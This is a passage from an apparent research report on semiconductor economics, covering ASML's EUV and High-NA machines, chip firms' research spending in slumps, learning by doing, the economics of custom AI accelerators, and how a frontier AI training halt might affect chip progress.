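Chipmakers stood to gain from cheaper production, which was TSMC's stated reason for joining. But ASML would sell the results to every manufacturer, so each had a reason to let the others pay. For example, if EUV research cost €900 million and saved each of three chipmakers €400 million, none would pay for it alone, but together they would gain €300 million. The chipmakers that did pay also bought ASML shares, which gave them an extra reward if the project succeeded. Intel bought at €39.91 a share, and the price had risen to €48 by the end of the year.

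Spread evenly, the research money would have come to €276 million a year, nearly half of what ASML spent on research in 2012. The money arrived slowly at first. Silicon Semiconductor reported that ASML expected €16 million from the programme in the first quarter of 2013, against research costs of €185 million.

ASML also agreed in October 2012 to buy Cymer for about $2.5 billion in cash and shares. It believed Cymer didn't have the resources to finish the EUV light source on its own, and that buying the company was the only way to avoid further delay. The combined company eventually finished the light source with help from TRUMPF, a German laser maker.

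These payments probably kept the project moving, but volume production still came five years late. Nobody can know how long the project would have taken without them. The larger wafers show the importance of demand more clearly. They were part of the same programme, but chipmakers never adopted them.

### High-NA machines and the AI boom

ASML's newest machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest printable feature 40 percent smaller. ASML began developing them in the 2010s, before AI companies were major chip buyers. Intel had the first commercial machine in place in 2024 and completed acceptance tests on an improved model in December 2025 (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*).

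In July 2026 ASML announced the first high-volume processor made partly with High NA EUV machines (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, ASML, 2026). Intel uses them for certain layers of some Panther Lake processors. Intel can also print those layers with standard EUV machines, so its use of High NA shows that the technology works in a factory, but not that chipmakers need it yet.

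Ten High-NA machines were running at four customers by September, and three more were on their way or being installed. Huang argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (2026) that adoption now depends mainly on whether chipmakers can justify the cost. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026) that a machine sells for up to $400 million. A machine can process 135 wafers an hour, and those in use are available 84 percent of the time, according to IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026).

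On these figures, a chipmaker that spreads $400 million over five years and uses the machine whenever it is available exposes about 990,000 wafers a year at about $80 per exposure, before electricity, staff and repairs. If orders fall and the machine stands idle for half of that time, the cost rises to about $160, so lower demand can make a working technology too expensive to adopt.

In June 2026, TSMC's chairman told shareholders that the company had bought High-NA machines for research but would not use them in production for now (TechNews, *台積電股東會》魏哲家*, 2026). But in September, TSMC said it would start using them in volume production in 2030. Samsung plans to do so in 2028. SK Hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, has also committed to the machines (魏, *High-NA EUV每台要價124億 4大晶片巨頭搶著要 ASML前景光明*, 2026).

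*TSMC to use ASML's next-gen machines for high-volume chip manufacturing* (Edelen, 2026) attributes TSMC's decision to AI-related demand. That is plausible, but TSMC had objected to the cost of High NA, and the September plan included a way to reduce it. With today's masks, a High-NA machine prints only half the usual area at a time, so chipmakers must join two exposures to make a large chip. This is a particular problem for AI accelerators, many of which are very large. TSMC and ASML want to double the length of the mask, with a test line by 2031 and production by 2033. ASML expects this to raise output by 40 percent, which would lower the cost per exposure from about $80 to $58.

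TSMC's next few nodes do not depend on High-NA EUV. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names A10 and A11, which come after A14, as the nodes most likely to use it.

AI has a clearer effect on orders for ASML's machines in general. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and warned that it could not keep up with AI demand (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*, 2026). *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reported that ASML expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers were trying to place orders for 2030. A queue this long would protect ASML's sales for a while if AI spending fell, unless customers cancelled.

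### What a five-year fall in demand could have stopped

The table compares the two theories at each stage and includes an estimate of what would have happened if chip demand had fallen sharply and stayed low for five years.

| Stage | Technology-push reading | Demand-pull reading | Likely effect of a five-year fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research, 1984–1992 | New mirrors made EUV possible | Telephone and chip companies expected to need finer chips | Small, because teams were small and partly public |
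| EUV LLC, 1997–2004 | EUV worked better than its rivals | Intel paid to keep improving its chips | Could have ended the programme, since public funding had stopped |
| Prototypes, 2005–2012 | The light source set the pace | Chipmakers could wait while older machines improved | Could have stopped development for years |
| Production machines, 2013–2019 | More money did not fix the light source on time | Customers promised funding and orders | Could have delayed factory use, but not erased what engineers had learned |
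| High NA, from 2024 | The machines already work | Chipmakers buy when they can keep them busy | Could delay wider use and the larger masks |

EUV was probably most vulnerable at the prototype stage. ASML was spending heavily on a machine that earned almost nothing, its rivals were leaving, and Cymer could not finish the light source alone. The 2009 slump was too short to test this, because ASML's sales almost tripled the following year. If sales had stayed at their 2009 level, operating losses of €163 million a year would have totalled about €815 million over five years. ASML had €1.04 billion in cash at the end of 2009. It might have survived, but only by using up most of its reserves or cutting research much further, and EUV would have been an obvious target.

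A training halt today would come later in the technology's development and affect fewer customers, because standard EUV machines already work, and phones and ordinary computers use most leading-edge logic. A fall in AI orders would threaten High NA more, especially the change to larger masks, which many suppliers must prepare for at the same time. Even then, chipmakers could keep making denser chips for some years with several exposures on standard EUV machines, as they did with 193 nm light, though each wafer would cost more.

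## How chip firms' research spending responds to sales

In 2009 ASML cut its research spending far less than its sales fell. Most chip firms do the same in a slump, and some don't cut research at all. Firms postpone new factories before they cut research. But past slumps were short, and firms that expected too few customers even in the long run have sometimes abandoned a whole technology.

### Research budgets in past slumps

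Chip firms' worldwide research spending fell in only four of the years between the 1980s and 2021, according to IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022). It fell by 10 percent in 2001, 1 percent in 2002, 10 percent in 2009 and 1 percent in 2019. The table compares three of these falls with the fall in chip sales.

| Year | Chip sales | Research spending | Response | Response allowing for growth |
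|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −32% | −10% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2009 | −9% | −10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | −12% | −1% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The response of research spending to sales is calculated with logarithms. This can understate the research spending lost in a slump, because even a flat budget is smaller than it would have been after a normal year's growth. The last column therefore assumes that sales and research would each have grown by 7 percent without the slump. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) reports similar average growth for American chip firms between 2001 and 2024, at 6.7 percent a year for sales and about 7.5 percent for research.

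The response was much stronger in 2009, perhaps because annual sales understate how bad the slump looked when firms set their budgets. Sales in early 2009 were about 30 percent lower than a year before, but they recovered quickly later in the year. Credit was also scarce. Qimonda, a German memory maker, went bankrupt, which ended its research. These figures come from only three slumps, so 0.4 is a rough guide to the response in an ordinary slump and 1.1 to the response in one that comes with a financial crisis.

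Research as a share of sales is a misleading measure in a slump because it can rise even when firms cut research. Firms spent 1 percent less on research in 2019 than in 2018, but EDACafe (2020) reported that research rose from 13.0 to 14.6 percent of sales. If a firm with sales of $100 and research spending of $13 loses 12 percent of its sales and trims research to $12.87, its research share rises to 14.6 percent.

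World chip sales fell by 8.2 percent in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024). American firms still spent about $59 billion on research that year, about the same as in 2022. However, memory chip sales fell the most, and most American firms make little memory.

Micron, the one large American memory maker, is therefore a better precedent for how a collapse in AI orders would affect research spending. Its sales halved, from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, and it made a large loss. It still spent $3.1 billion on research in each year, and instead cut capital spending from about $12 billion to less than $8 billion.

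A research cut like those of 2001 and 2009 has little effect on chip density if it is brief. In the law of motion for chip density, 10 percent less research effort lowers growth from 35 to 31.5 percent a year. If the cut lasted one year, density would fall about five weeks behind its previous trend.

### Why firms cut factories before research

Capital spending, which goes into factories and machines, swings much more than research spending. It fell by 29 percent in 2001, and sales of chipmaking equipment fell by 37 percent, according to Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002). In 2009 capital spending fell by 40 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor Industry CapEx Set for Steepest Decline Since 2008*, though the research firm Gartner estimated 48 percent. Research spending fell about a third as much as capital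 spending in 2001, and a quarter as much or less in 2009.

A chipmaker with idle machines doesn't need more right away and can order them later, but a research team is harder to rebuild once its members have found other jobs. A firm that skips a generation of technology may also lose its customers to a rival that developed it.

Capital spending has usually recovered quickly after slumps. IC Insights' *Five of the past six semiconductor industry capex downturns have lasted two years* (2019) found that after every slump between 1983 and 2010, spending rose by at least 45 percent two years later. After the 2012–2013 slump, however, spending did not jump until 2017. Most chipmakers waited for four to six good quarters before expanding much. If they did the same after a training halt, AI developers would at first be limited to existing factories.

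Progress can slow when capital spending falls, even if research budgets hold steady. In Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, processors improve because their makers repeatedly adopt better generations of equipment. A chipmaker that puts off buying new equipment delays the improvement, even when the equipment is ready. It also deprives equipment makers of the sales that fund their research.

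### Technologies that waited for customers

Individual decisions show more directly than industry totals how managers weigh expected demand. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries, then one of the largest foundries, stopped work on its 7-nanometre process. It had already designed most of the process, but it expected too few customers to justify spending billions of dollars on factory capacity. Chip sales were booming that year, so the decision reflected what the firm expected of its own long-term market.

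GlobalFoundries' exit from 7-nanometre development probably did little to slow the industry's progress. TSMC was already producing 7-nanometre chips, and AMD, GlobalFoundries' most important customer for advanced chips, moved its designs there. GlobalFoundries would have repeated much of what TSMC had done. If demand fell for every foundry at once, there might be no rival ready to take over.

Chipmakers gave up on 450-millimetre wafers. Each would have 2.25 times the area of the usual 300-millimetre wafer and yield more than twice as many chips. But the change required new versions of nearly every machine, and equipment makers feared they would sell too few to recover the cost. ASML paused its work in 2013 after its customers postponed their plans, even though those customers had promised to fund part of the work.

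More recently, in July 2025, Intel told investors that it might pause or drop its 14A process, the successor to 18A, if it couldn't win a large outside customer. Van Gerven recalls in *Intel exudes optimism about 14A node* (2026) that Intel would decide in 2026.

Intel kept developing its 14A manufacturing process. Managers said in January that they would pay for research before they had orders, but would not build capacity for outside customers without signed contracts (*Intel Ties 14A Wafer Capacity Expansion to Customer Commitments*, 2026). By September, Intel's finance chief said customers mostly wanted to know how much capacity they could have (van Gerven, 2026, *Intel signals external customer wins for 14A foundry process*). Digital Citizen's *Intel Moves 14A High Volume Production Forward to 2028* reported that Intel had brought volume production forward by a year, to 2028.

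In November Intel announced its first outside customer for the 18A family, but the contract is for 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, not 14A (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*).

Intel was cautious about adding capacity and cancelled factories in three countries, but then ran out of capacity, according to James (2026) in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*.

The 14A case is ambiguous evidence for demand pull. Intel clearly thought that finishing research on a new process might not be worthwhile without more buyers. But Intel's warning may also have been meant to pressure customers and the American government, which wants advanced chips made at home. A month later, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, and Nvidia then agreed to invest $5 billion. Intel therefore never had to show whether it would have cancelled the process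 for lack of customers alone.

### Whether competition makes firms innovate faster

A slump can also remove competitors, and economists disagree about how that affects research. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied the market for personal computer processors, where Intel had one serious rival. They modeled both firms' choices of prices and research spending, along with computer owners' decisions about when to upgrade. They fitted the model to industry data and then used it to simulate the market without AMD.

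Without competition from AMD, Intel would have innovated more, and processor quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster (for example, 41.7 percent a year instead of 40). Like Nvidia today, Intel had to keep improving its product to sell to people who already owned one, and without AMD it could have charged more for each improvement. Higher prices would still have left buyers worse off by $12 billion a year.

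Less extreme changes had a different effect on buyers. In Goettler and Gordon's model, shutting AMD out of half the market benefited buyers because the gains from faster innovation built up over time and outweighed the higher prices.

According to an abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the study, competition does increase innovation if the market is growing fast, or if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price (Goettler, 2011). AI companies in a boom fit that description better than home computer owners did. On this reasoning, losing a rival would slow innovation in AI chips during a boom but might not in a stagnant market.

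The 4.2 percent figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on how well the model describes the two firms. It is also small compared with the effect of research effort in the law of motion, where a 10 percent cut in effort slows density growth by 10 percent. The number of competitors therefore probably matters less to the pace of progress than how much the remaining firms spend on research.

### Learning by doing

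Demand can also make chips cheaper without any change in research, because manufacturers learn from practice, as they did with the first integrated circuits. They find the causes of defects, adjust their machines and waste less material. Economists call this learning by doing. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much firms learned from producing seven generations of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, between 1974 and 1992. The average learning rate was 20 percent. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, and as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

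Suppose a memory maker has produced 100 million units and makes another 100 million a year. Each unit costs $100 to make, and that cost falls 20 percent every time the firm's cumulative output doubles. After three years, output has doubled twice to 400 million units, and the unit cost is $64. If orders halve at the start, cumulative output reaches only 250 million units and the unit cost is $74, or 16 percent higher. In an industry-wide slump, the firm would also learn less from its rivals.

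A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found that firms learn most at the beginning of a product's life. In a slump, losing orders for a new generation of high-bandwidth memory would therefore do more harm than losing the same number for an old one. The study also found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms that make several products at once, so the 20 percent estimate may be too high. Part of the fall in cost may also have come from research, as with the early integrated circuits.

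Learning by doing is also mostly specific to one generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found that experience carried over to the next generation in only two of the seven cases. A firm that misses three years of practice on one kind of memory will have higher costs for that product but may start the next one with hardly any disadvantage, whereas lost research sets back every later generation. Through learning by doing, AI spending therefore strongly affects the cost of chips sold during a halt, but has less effect on chips several generations later.

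### How much AI pays for in 2026

Nvidia depends on AI more than any other large chip firm. In the financial year that ended in January 2026, it had revenue of about $216 billion, roughly 90 percent of it from data centres, and spent about $18.5 billion on research. Three years earlier, it had revenue of $27 billion and spent $7.3 billion on research. Revenue grew eightfold, while research spending grew only about two and a half times. On average, research spending rose about 0.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in revenue.

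Because Nvidia's research spending had grown much more slowly than its sales, the company could lose a lot of business before it had to cut research. If its revenue halved, the same research budget would be 17 percent of sales, still less than the 27 percent of three years earlier. Its high profit margins would also help it sustain that spending.

TSMC's dependence on AI is harder to measure. The company groups its revenue by what the chips are for, and "high-performance computing" accounted for 53 percent of revenue in the last quarter of 2024 and 55 percent a year later, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, its share was 66 percent, while smartphones accounted for 22 percent (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Those shares were worth about $26.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

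TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* notes that high-performance computing includes processors for laptops, desktops and game consoles, so not all of it is AI. TSMC told investors that AI accelerators alone brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. That is more than the 12 percent of advanced logic dies that Epoch AI attributes to the largest AI chip designers, partly because TSMC also charges for packaging. The accelerators' share of revenue has probably risen since, and AI data centres also buy ordinary processors and networking chips.

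If AI orders halved, TSMC's revenue might fall by 9 percent if AI is 18 percent of revenue, or by as much as 33 percent if AI is the whole category. With a response of 0.4, research spending would fall by 4 to 15 percent. The earlier estimate of a 6 percent fall in orders for leading-edge logic was based on the number of dies in 2025. It is close to the lower end of the revenue range and may well be too low for 2026.

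TSMC could keep funding its research, since it held $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026, enough to pay for 14 years of research at the 2025 rate. TSMC says a new process such as A14 takes five to seven years to develop, equip and bring to high volume. A14 should enter volume production in 2028, with two variants a year later, and both smartphone and AI customers are designing chips for it. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that more customers are taking part than at the same stage of the current 2-nanometre process. A halt that began in 2027 would be unlikely to stop A14.

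Spending on factories is less certain than spending on research. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, seven or eight times its research budget for 2025. When an analyst asked about the timetable for its new American factories, its chief executive said "the schedule will depend on the market situation".

Memory makers are also expanding quickly, and a fall in demand would hurt them more. SEMI expects sales of DRAM-making equipment to grow 39 percent to $38.8 billion in 2026 and reach $56.9 billion in 2028, partly because of demand for high-bandwidth memory. In Electronic Design's *What Happens When Hyperscalers Take Their Foot Off the Accelerator?* (2025), the memory analyst Jim Handy warns that when a DRAM shortage turns into a glut, prices drop to the cost of production within about two quarters, often falling 60 percent. Handy expects that if the big cloud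 companies paused their spending, the memory market would collapse and shipments of AI processors would fall by less. He thought this was likely in 2026, but demand kept growing.

AI's share of sales across the whole chip industry can only be roughly estimated. Chips make up more than half of capital spending on AI data centres, according to LaRocca. America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, so at least $335 billion would go to chips. That is about a third of the $975 billion in chip sales that Deloitte (2026) expects for the year. The estimate includes some clusters that do ordinary cloud computing, which makes it too high, but it also leaves out smaller AI companies and buyers in other countries, which makes it too low.

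AI's share of chip research is probably similar to its share of chip sales or a little higher, since designers such as Nvidia spend more of their sales on research than manufacturers do. American chip firms spent 21.5 percent of sales on research in 2023, while Taiwanese firms spent 7 percent and South Korean firms, mostly memory makers, spent 10.2 percent, according to DIGITIMES. The share of an AI company's payment for an accelerator that funds research therefore depends heavily on how much the designer keeps and how much goes to the foundry and the memory maker.

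### Applying past slumps to a training halt

In the first year or two of a halt, chip firms would probably act as they did in 2001 or 2023, cutting spending sharply on factories but only a little on research, because every earlier slump ended soon. If they became convinced that AI customers would not return, they would act more like GlobalFoundries than Micron, and might end research aimed mainly at AI.

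If frontier training halted, however, companies would still need chips to run existing models, and some might take over orders that others cancelled. In June 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst told Axios that demand for AI computing power was at least five times the supply (*Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment*). Such estimates are unreliable in a boom, when buyers often ask for more than they need, but they suggest that waiting buyers would soften the effect of the first cancellations.

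Buyers outside AI would also remain. In 2024, communications equipment (including phones), cars, consumer goods, industrial machines and government purchases accounted for about 65 percent of chip sales, and personal computers accounted for part of the other 35 percent. These buyers' share of sales has fallen since then, but they still spend more than enough to support research at most foundries and tool makers.

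## Market size and the design of specialised chips

If AI customers stopped buying, the remaining customers would still pay for chip research but would want different chips. Demand can therefore change the direction of progress even when it hardly changes the rate. The effect should be strongest for specialised chips, which do a few kinds of calculation very fast, because each design has to earn back its cost from relatively few customers.

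### The end of Dennard scaling

For decades, engineers could make processors faster without making them hotter. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to change its voltage), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. A smaller transistor has less capacitance. As long as engineers could also lower the voltage with each shrink, each square millimetre of chip gave off no more heat than before, even though its transistors switched faster. Engineers call this pattern Dennard scaling.

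Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. The table shows the effects of shrinking a transistor to 0.7 times its old dimensions, with and without lowering the voltage. Each figure is a multiple of the old value.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage stays, faster switching | Voltage stays, same switching speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
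| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Switching speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Heat per area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

With the voltage unchanged, even transistors that switch no faster than before give off 40 percent more heat per square millimetre. Some chips now have more transistors than they can switch on at once without overheating.

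When heat limits a chip's performance, the chip can do more only by using less energy per calculation. Specialised circuits achieve this by working in parallel, moving less data and representing numbers with fewer digits. According to *Arch2030* (2016), a research agenda for computer architecture, such circuits can use as little as a ten-thousandth of the energy per operation that software on a general-purpose chip needs.

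General-purpose processors (CPUs), which can run any program, began to improve more slowly. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, report that performance on a standard test rose 52 percent a year from 1985 to 2005 and 22 percent a year afterwards. Growth in performance per dollar slowed even more, from 48 percent a year in 2000–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. The performance-per-dollar figures come from an official price index, which reflects chipmakers' pricing as well as their technology, so they may exaggerate the technical slowdown.

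### When a specialised chip repays its design cost

Before the slowdown, people who wanted a faster chip could usually wait for the next generation of general-purpose hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) points out that this new hardware could quickly overtake a specialised design, and that the few attempts to build specialised research supercomputers did not last.

Thompson and Spanuth turned this into a model. A buyer can spend the same money on one specialised chip or on a series of general chips, replacing each with a newer one. The specialised chip starts out s times as fast but never improves, while general chips improve at a rate g each year. If the money would pay for T years of general chips, the two options do the same amount of work when

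s = ((1 + g)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + g))

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over those years, relative to the first one.

T depends on how many specialised chips the designer sells. Thompson and Spanuth assume that either kind of chip costs $50 to manufacture. A general chip bears another $50 of fixed costs and lasts four years. Designing the specialised chip costs $30 million, which the designer spreads over N chips. If both sellers add the same percentage markup,

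T = 4 × (50 + 30,000,000/N) / 100

A specialised chip that is ten times as fast as a general chip only just breaks even if it sells 167,000 units and general chips improve by 48 percent a year. Each specialised chip costs $230, including $180 of design cost. Ten general chips with the same combined speed would cost $1,000, which is $770 more. However, $230 also pays for 2.3 general chips, used one after another for 9.2 years. Over that time, the improving general chips do as much work as the specialised chip, equal to 92 years of work by today's general chip.

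If general chips improve by only 8 percent a year, they do about 13 years' worth of today's work in the same period, a seventh as much. The specialised chip is then worth designing for a market of only 27,000, about a sixth of the size. The table's 22 percent column applies the same formula to the slower growth on the speed test. The other columns are Thompson and Spanuth's results.

| Speed advantage | Chips needed if general chips improve 48% a year | 22% a year | 8% a year |
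|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 278,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 74,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 39,000 | 15,000 |

At sales of 27,000, the specialised chip costs almost twelve times as much as a general one, so the model compares them over about 46 years of use, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip. A more realistic buyer might use the chip for eight years and compare the cost per unit of work. The break-even volume for a tenfold advantage then still falls by a factor of six as general progress slows, from about 128,000 to 21,000, so the main result doesn't depend on the long lifetime.

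The volume needed to break even is proportional to the fixed cost, which may include rewriting software. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting costs $11 per line, so a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million, which makes little difference. Rewriting Microsoft Office would add about $500 million and raise the break-even volume almost 18-fold. Users who have already paid to rewrite their programs also have a reason not to switch back.

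### Whether specialised chips take money from general ones

CPUs improved for decades partly because they had so many uses. Sales to more buyers paid for more research, which led to better chips, and these attracted still more buyers. Economists call such a product a general purpose technology.

Not every product with many uses develops this way. Around 1917 the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50, which people could attach to various appliances. Thompson and Spanuth think such motors might have become standard if they had improved as fast as processors later did. They didn't, and appliance makers eventually built a different motor into each product.

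Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle in which CPU sales funded better CPUs is now running in reverse. When CPUs improve slowly, large users switch to specialised chips. The remaining users provide less money for research, so CPUs improve even more slowly and more users leave. Applications with enough demand get their own fast chips, while others depend on CPUs that hardly improve.

Thompson and Spanuth have evidence for each part of the cycle. By 2016 people were replacing their computers every five or six years instead of every four. Intel's fixed costs rose from 60 percent of its variable costs to over 100 percent in a decade, and the number of companies making leading-edge chips fell from 25 to 4. But this evidence does not show how much each change contributed to the next. They consider the physical limits on transistors the most important outside cause, so the process may have begun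 with technology and only later involved demand.

The strongest objection is that a foundry can make both CPUs and accelerators with the same process and machines, even though their designs differ. TechNode (2025) reported in June that Apple, MediaTek, Qualcomm, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all booked capacity on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. When a cloud company moves its work from CPUs to its own accelerators, Intel or AMD may lose sales, but the foundry can still earn money to develop its next process.

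Thompson and Spanuth expected specialised chips to contribute less to the newest processes, because older processes are often cheaper for such chips. That makes sense for chips with small markets, but AI accelerators have moved to the leading edge. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Meta's chips went from 7 to 5 nanometres, and reportedly to 3, while Broadcom, which helps other firms design custom chips, is already shipping a 2-nanometre chip.

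AI has also invalidated one of Thompson and Spanuth's extrapolations. They projected that if the trends of 2018 continued, then sometime between 2026 and 2032 a single new factory per process node would cost as much as the industry earned in a year. They took this as a sign that the trends could not last. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* puts the cost of a large 2-nanometre factory at $28 billion, and Deloitte expects chip sales of $975 billion in 2026, so one factory costs about 3 percent of yearly sales.

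AI spending benefits some chips more than others. A better transistor can also improve a laptop processor, but work on connecting an accelerator to a dozen stacks of memory mostly doesn't. AI orders can therefore support manufacturing research while CPU designers lose customers.

### Custom accelerators in 2025 and 2026

Designing a chip has become much more expensive since Thompson and Spanuth's estimate. The consultancy IBS puts a fairly large 2-nanometre design at $725 million, including $314 million for software and $154 million for checking that the design works, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. This assumes the firm starts from scratch, but most firms can reuse earlier designs. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave an estimate of $500 million for OpenAI's planned chip. Each design also needs its own set of masks. SemiAnalysis, a research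 firm, says a set cost a little over $1 million at 28 nanometres but about $40 million at 3 nanometres.

In AI, Nvidia's GPUs now serve as the general-purpose chip. They run many kinds of AI model as well as graphics and scientific software, while Google's TPU is built mainly for neural networks. The price-performance of AI chips improved by 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, close to the peak rate for CPUs. By Thompson and Spanuth's reasoning, such rapid improvement should have made it hard for more specialised chips to compete.

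Specialised chips have spread anyway, partly because Nvidia's prices are high. The model assumes equal markups, but Nvidia charges five or six times what its B200 costs to make, and a cloud company that designs its own chip avoids that markup. Google claims that owning and running its Ironwood TPU costs about 44 percent less than owning and running a comparable Nvidia server. If the same percentage applied to a $35,000 chip, Google would save $15,400 per chip and recover a $725 million design cost after about 47,000 chips.

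In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom would ship 47,000 chips in less than a week. If Nvidia cut its price to $25,000 and the TPU's cost stayed the same, Google would save only $5,400 per chip and need 134,000 chips to break even.

Expected demand also explains why Google started making TPUs. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centre capacity. It decided to design a specialised chip instead of filling new data centres with CPUs or GPUs.

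Google now has enough demand to design chips more often. *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company went from one TPU every two years to two in a single year, and *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026) describes a six-month cycle. If each design costs the same, a six-month cycle costs four times as much per year as a two-year one. Performance won't necessarily improve four times as fast, because some designs may be versions for different uses.

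AI may be making chip design cheaper. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it and Broadcom had taken OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, from design to production in nine months with help from OpenAI's models. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2026 that adapting a library of basic circuits to a new process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) points out that firms use specialised systems only when the gain in performance exceeds the cost of building them. If AI halved the cost of design, the number of chips needed to break even would also halve.

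Companies sometimes design chips for other reasons. Reuters reported that OpenAI saw its chip partly as a bargaining tool with suppliers. A design that never breaks even by itself may still pay off if it leads Nvidia to charge less.

### Which designs would lose their market in a training halt

A halt would do most harm to chips that are useful only for training frontier models, but few designs are that narrow. Tesla designed its Dojo chip for training, but disbanded the team in August 2025 and now relies on Nvidia for that work. It kept developing its AI5 and AI6 chips, which run finished models. Tesla made this choice during a boom, so falling demand for training was not the reason, but the example shows that a company can give up a training design and continue developing chips for running models.

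Most custom chips already run models. The table's volumes come from different periods, and its last column is a judgement about a halt in which people keep using existing models.

| Chip | Reported scale | Main work | Likely market during a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | About 800,000 shipped by Broadcom in one quarter | Training and running models | Smaller, but still large |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About 1.4 million | Training and running models, largely for Anthropic | Depends heavily on one developer |
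| Meta MTIA | Hundreds of thousands | Running models for Facebook and Instagram | Little changed |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | In use since January 2026 | Running OpenAI's models and Copilot | Little changed |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Large deployments planned | Running language models | Depends on use of existing models |
| Nvidia GPUs | About 70% of the AI chip market | Frontier training and many other uses | Fewer training orders, other uses remain |

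The Trainium2 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which lowered an earlier estimate of 2.5 million. Amazon's position is unusual because Anthropic is by far the largest user of its Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. Google is also becoming more dependent on frontier developers. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments involve them. If a halt made these developers expect less revenue, they might order fewer chips for running models too.

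Even so, the largest programmes could lose most of their orders and still justify new designs. If Google lost 90 percent of its orders, Broadcom would still ship 80,000 TPUs a quarter, more than the 47,000 needed to recover the design cost in the example. Google would probably design new chips less often, though. A company that expected to sell only 50,000 chips over a design's life would fall short of break-even if it lost even a tenth of those sales.

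A halt might make some specialised chips more attractive. Designers currently have to guess what models will look like when a chip is ready. Microsoft's Maia 100 was reportedly better suited to image processing than to generative AI, and Microsoft never used it widely in its AI services. If models changed little for several years, the risk of guessing wrong would be smaller, and a firm could spread the cost of a very narrow design over a longer period. It might even build one model's structure into the circuits. Slower progress in Nvidia's GPUs would also give custom chips more time before general-purpose chips overtook them.

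Engineers would then work more on running models cheaply and less on connecting thousands of chips for a single training run. Suppose chips had been improving by 40 percent a year for both purposes, and during a halt the rate rose to 45 percent for running models and fell to 25 percent for training. After three years, chips would be 3.05 times as good at running models but 1.95 times as good at training. Anyone who estimated the hardware overhang from the cost of running models would overstate the improvement for training by more than half.

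The real gap could be smaller, because the two kinds of work overlap. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers train a model on its own attempts at a task, and much of the computation goes into running the model to produce those attempts. Chips made for another market can also work well for training. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the image recognition model that started the deep learning boom, on graphics chips that Nvidia had developed mainly for video games.

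## Chip cost and chip price

Engineers can make computation cheaper to produce without lowering its price. The difference goes to the seller's gross margin, the share of a product's price left after the direct cost of making it. Margins rise when buyers compete for scarce chips and fall when supply exceeds demand, so a trend in price-performance reflects both technical progress and the state of the market.

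### From production cost to price

If a chip costs C to make and the seller's gross margin is m, then

price = C / (1 − m)

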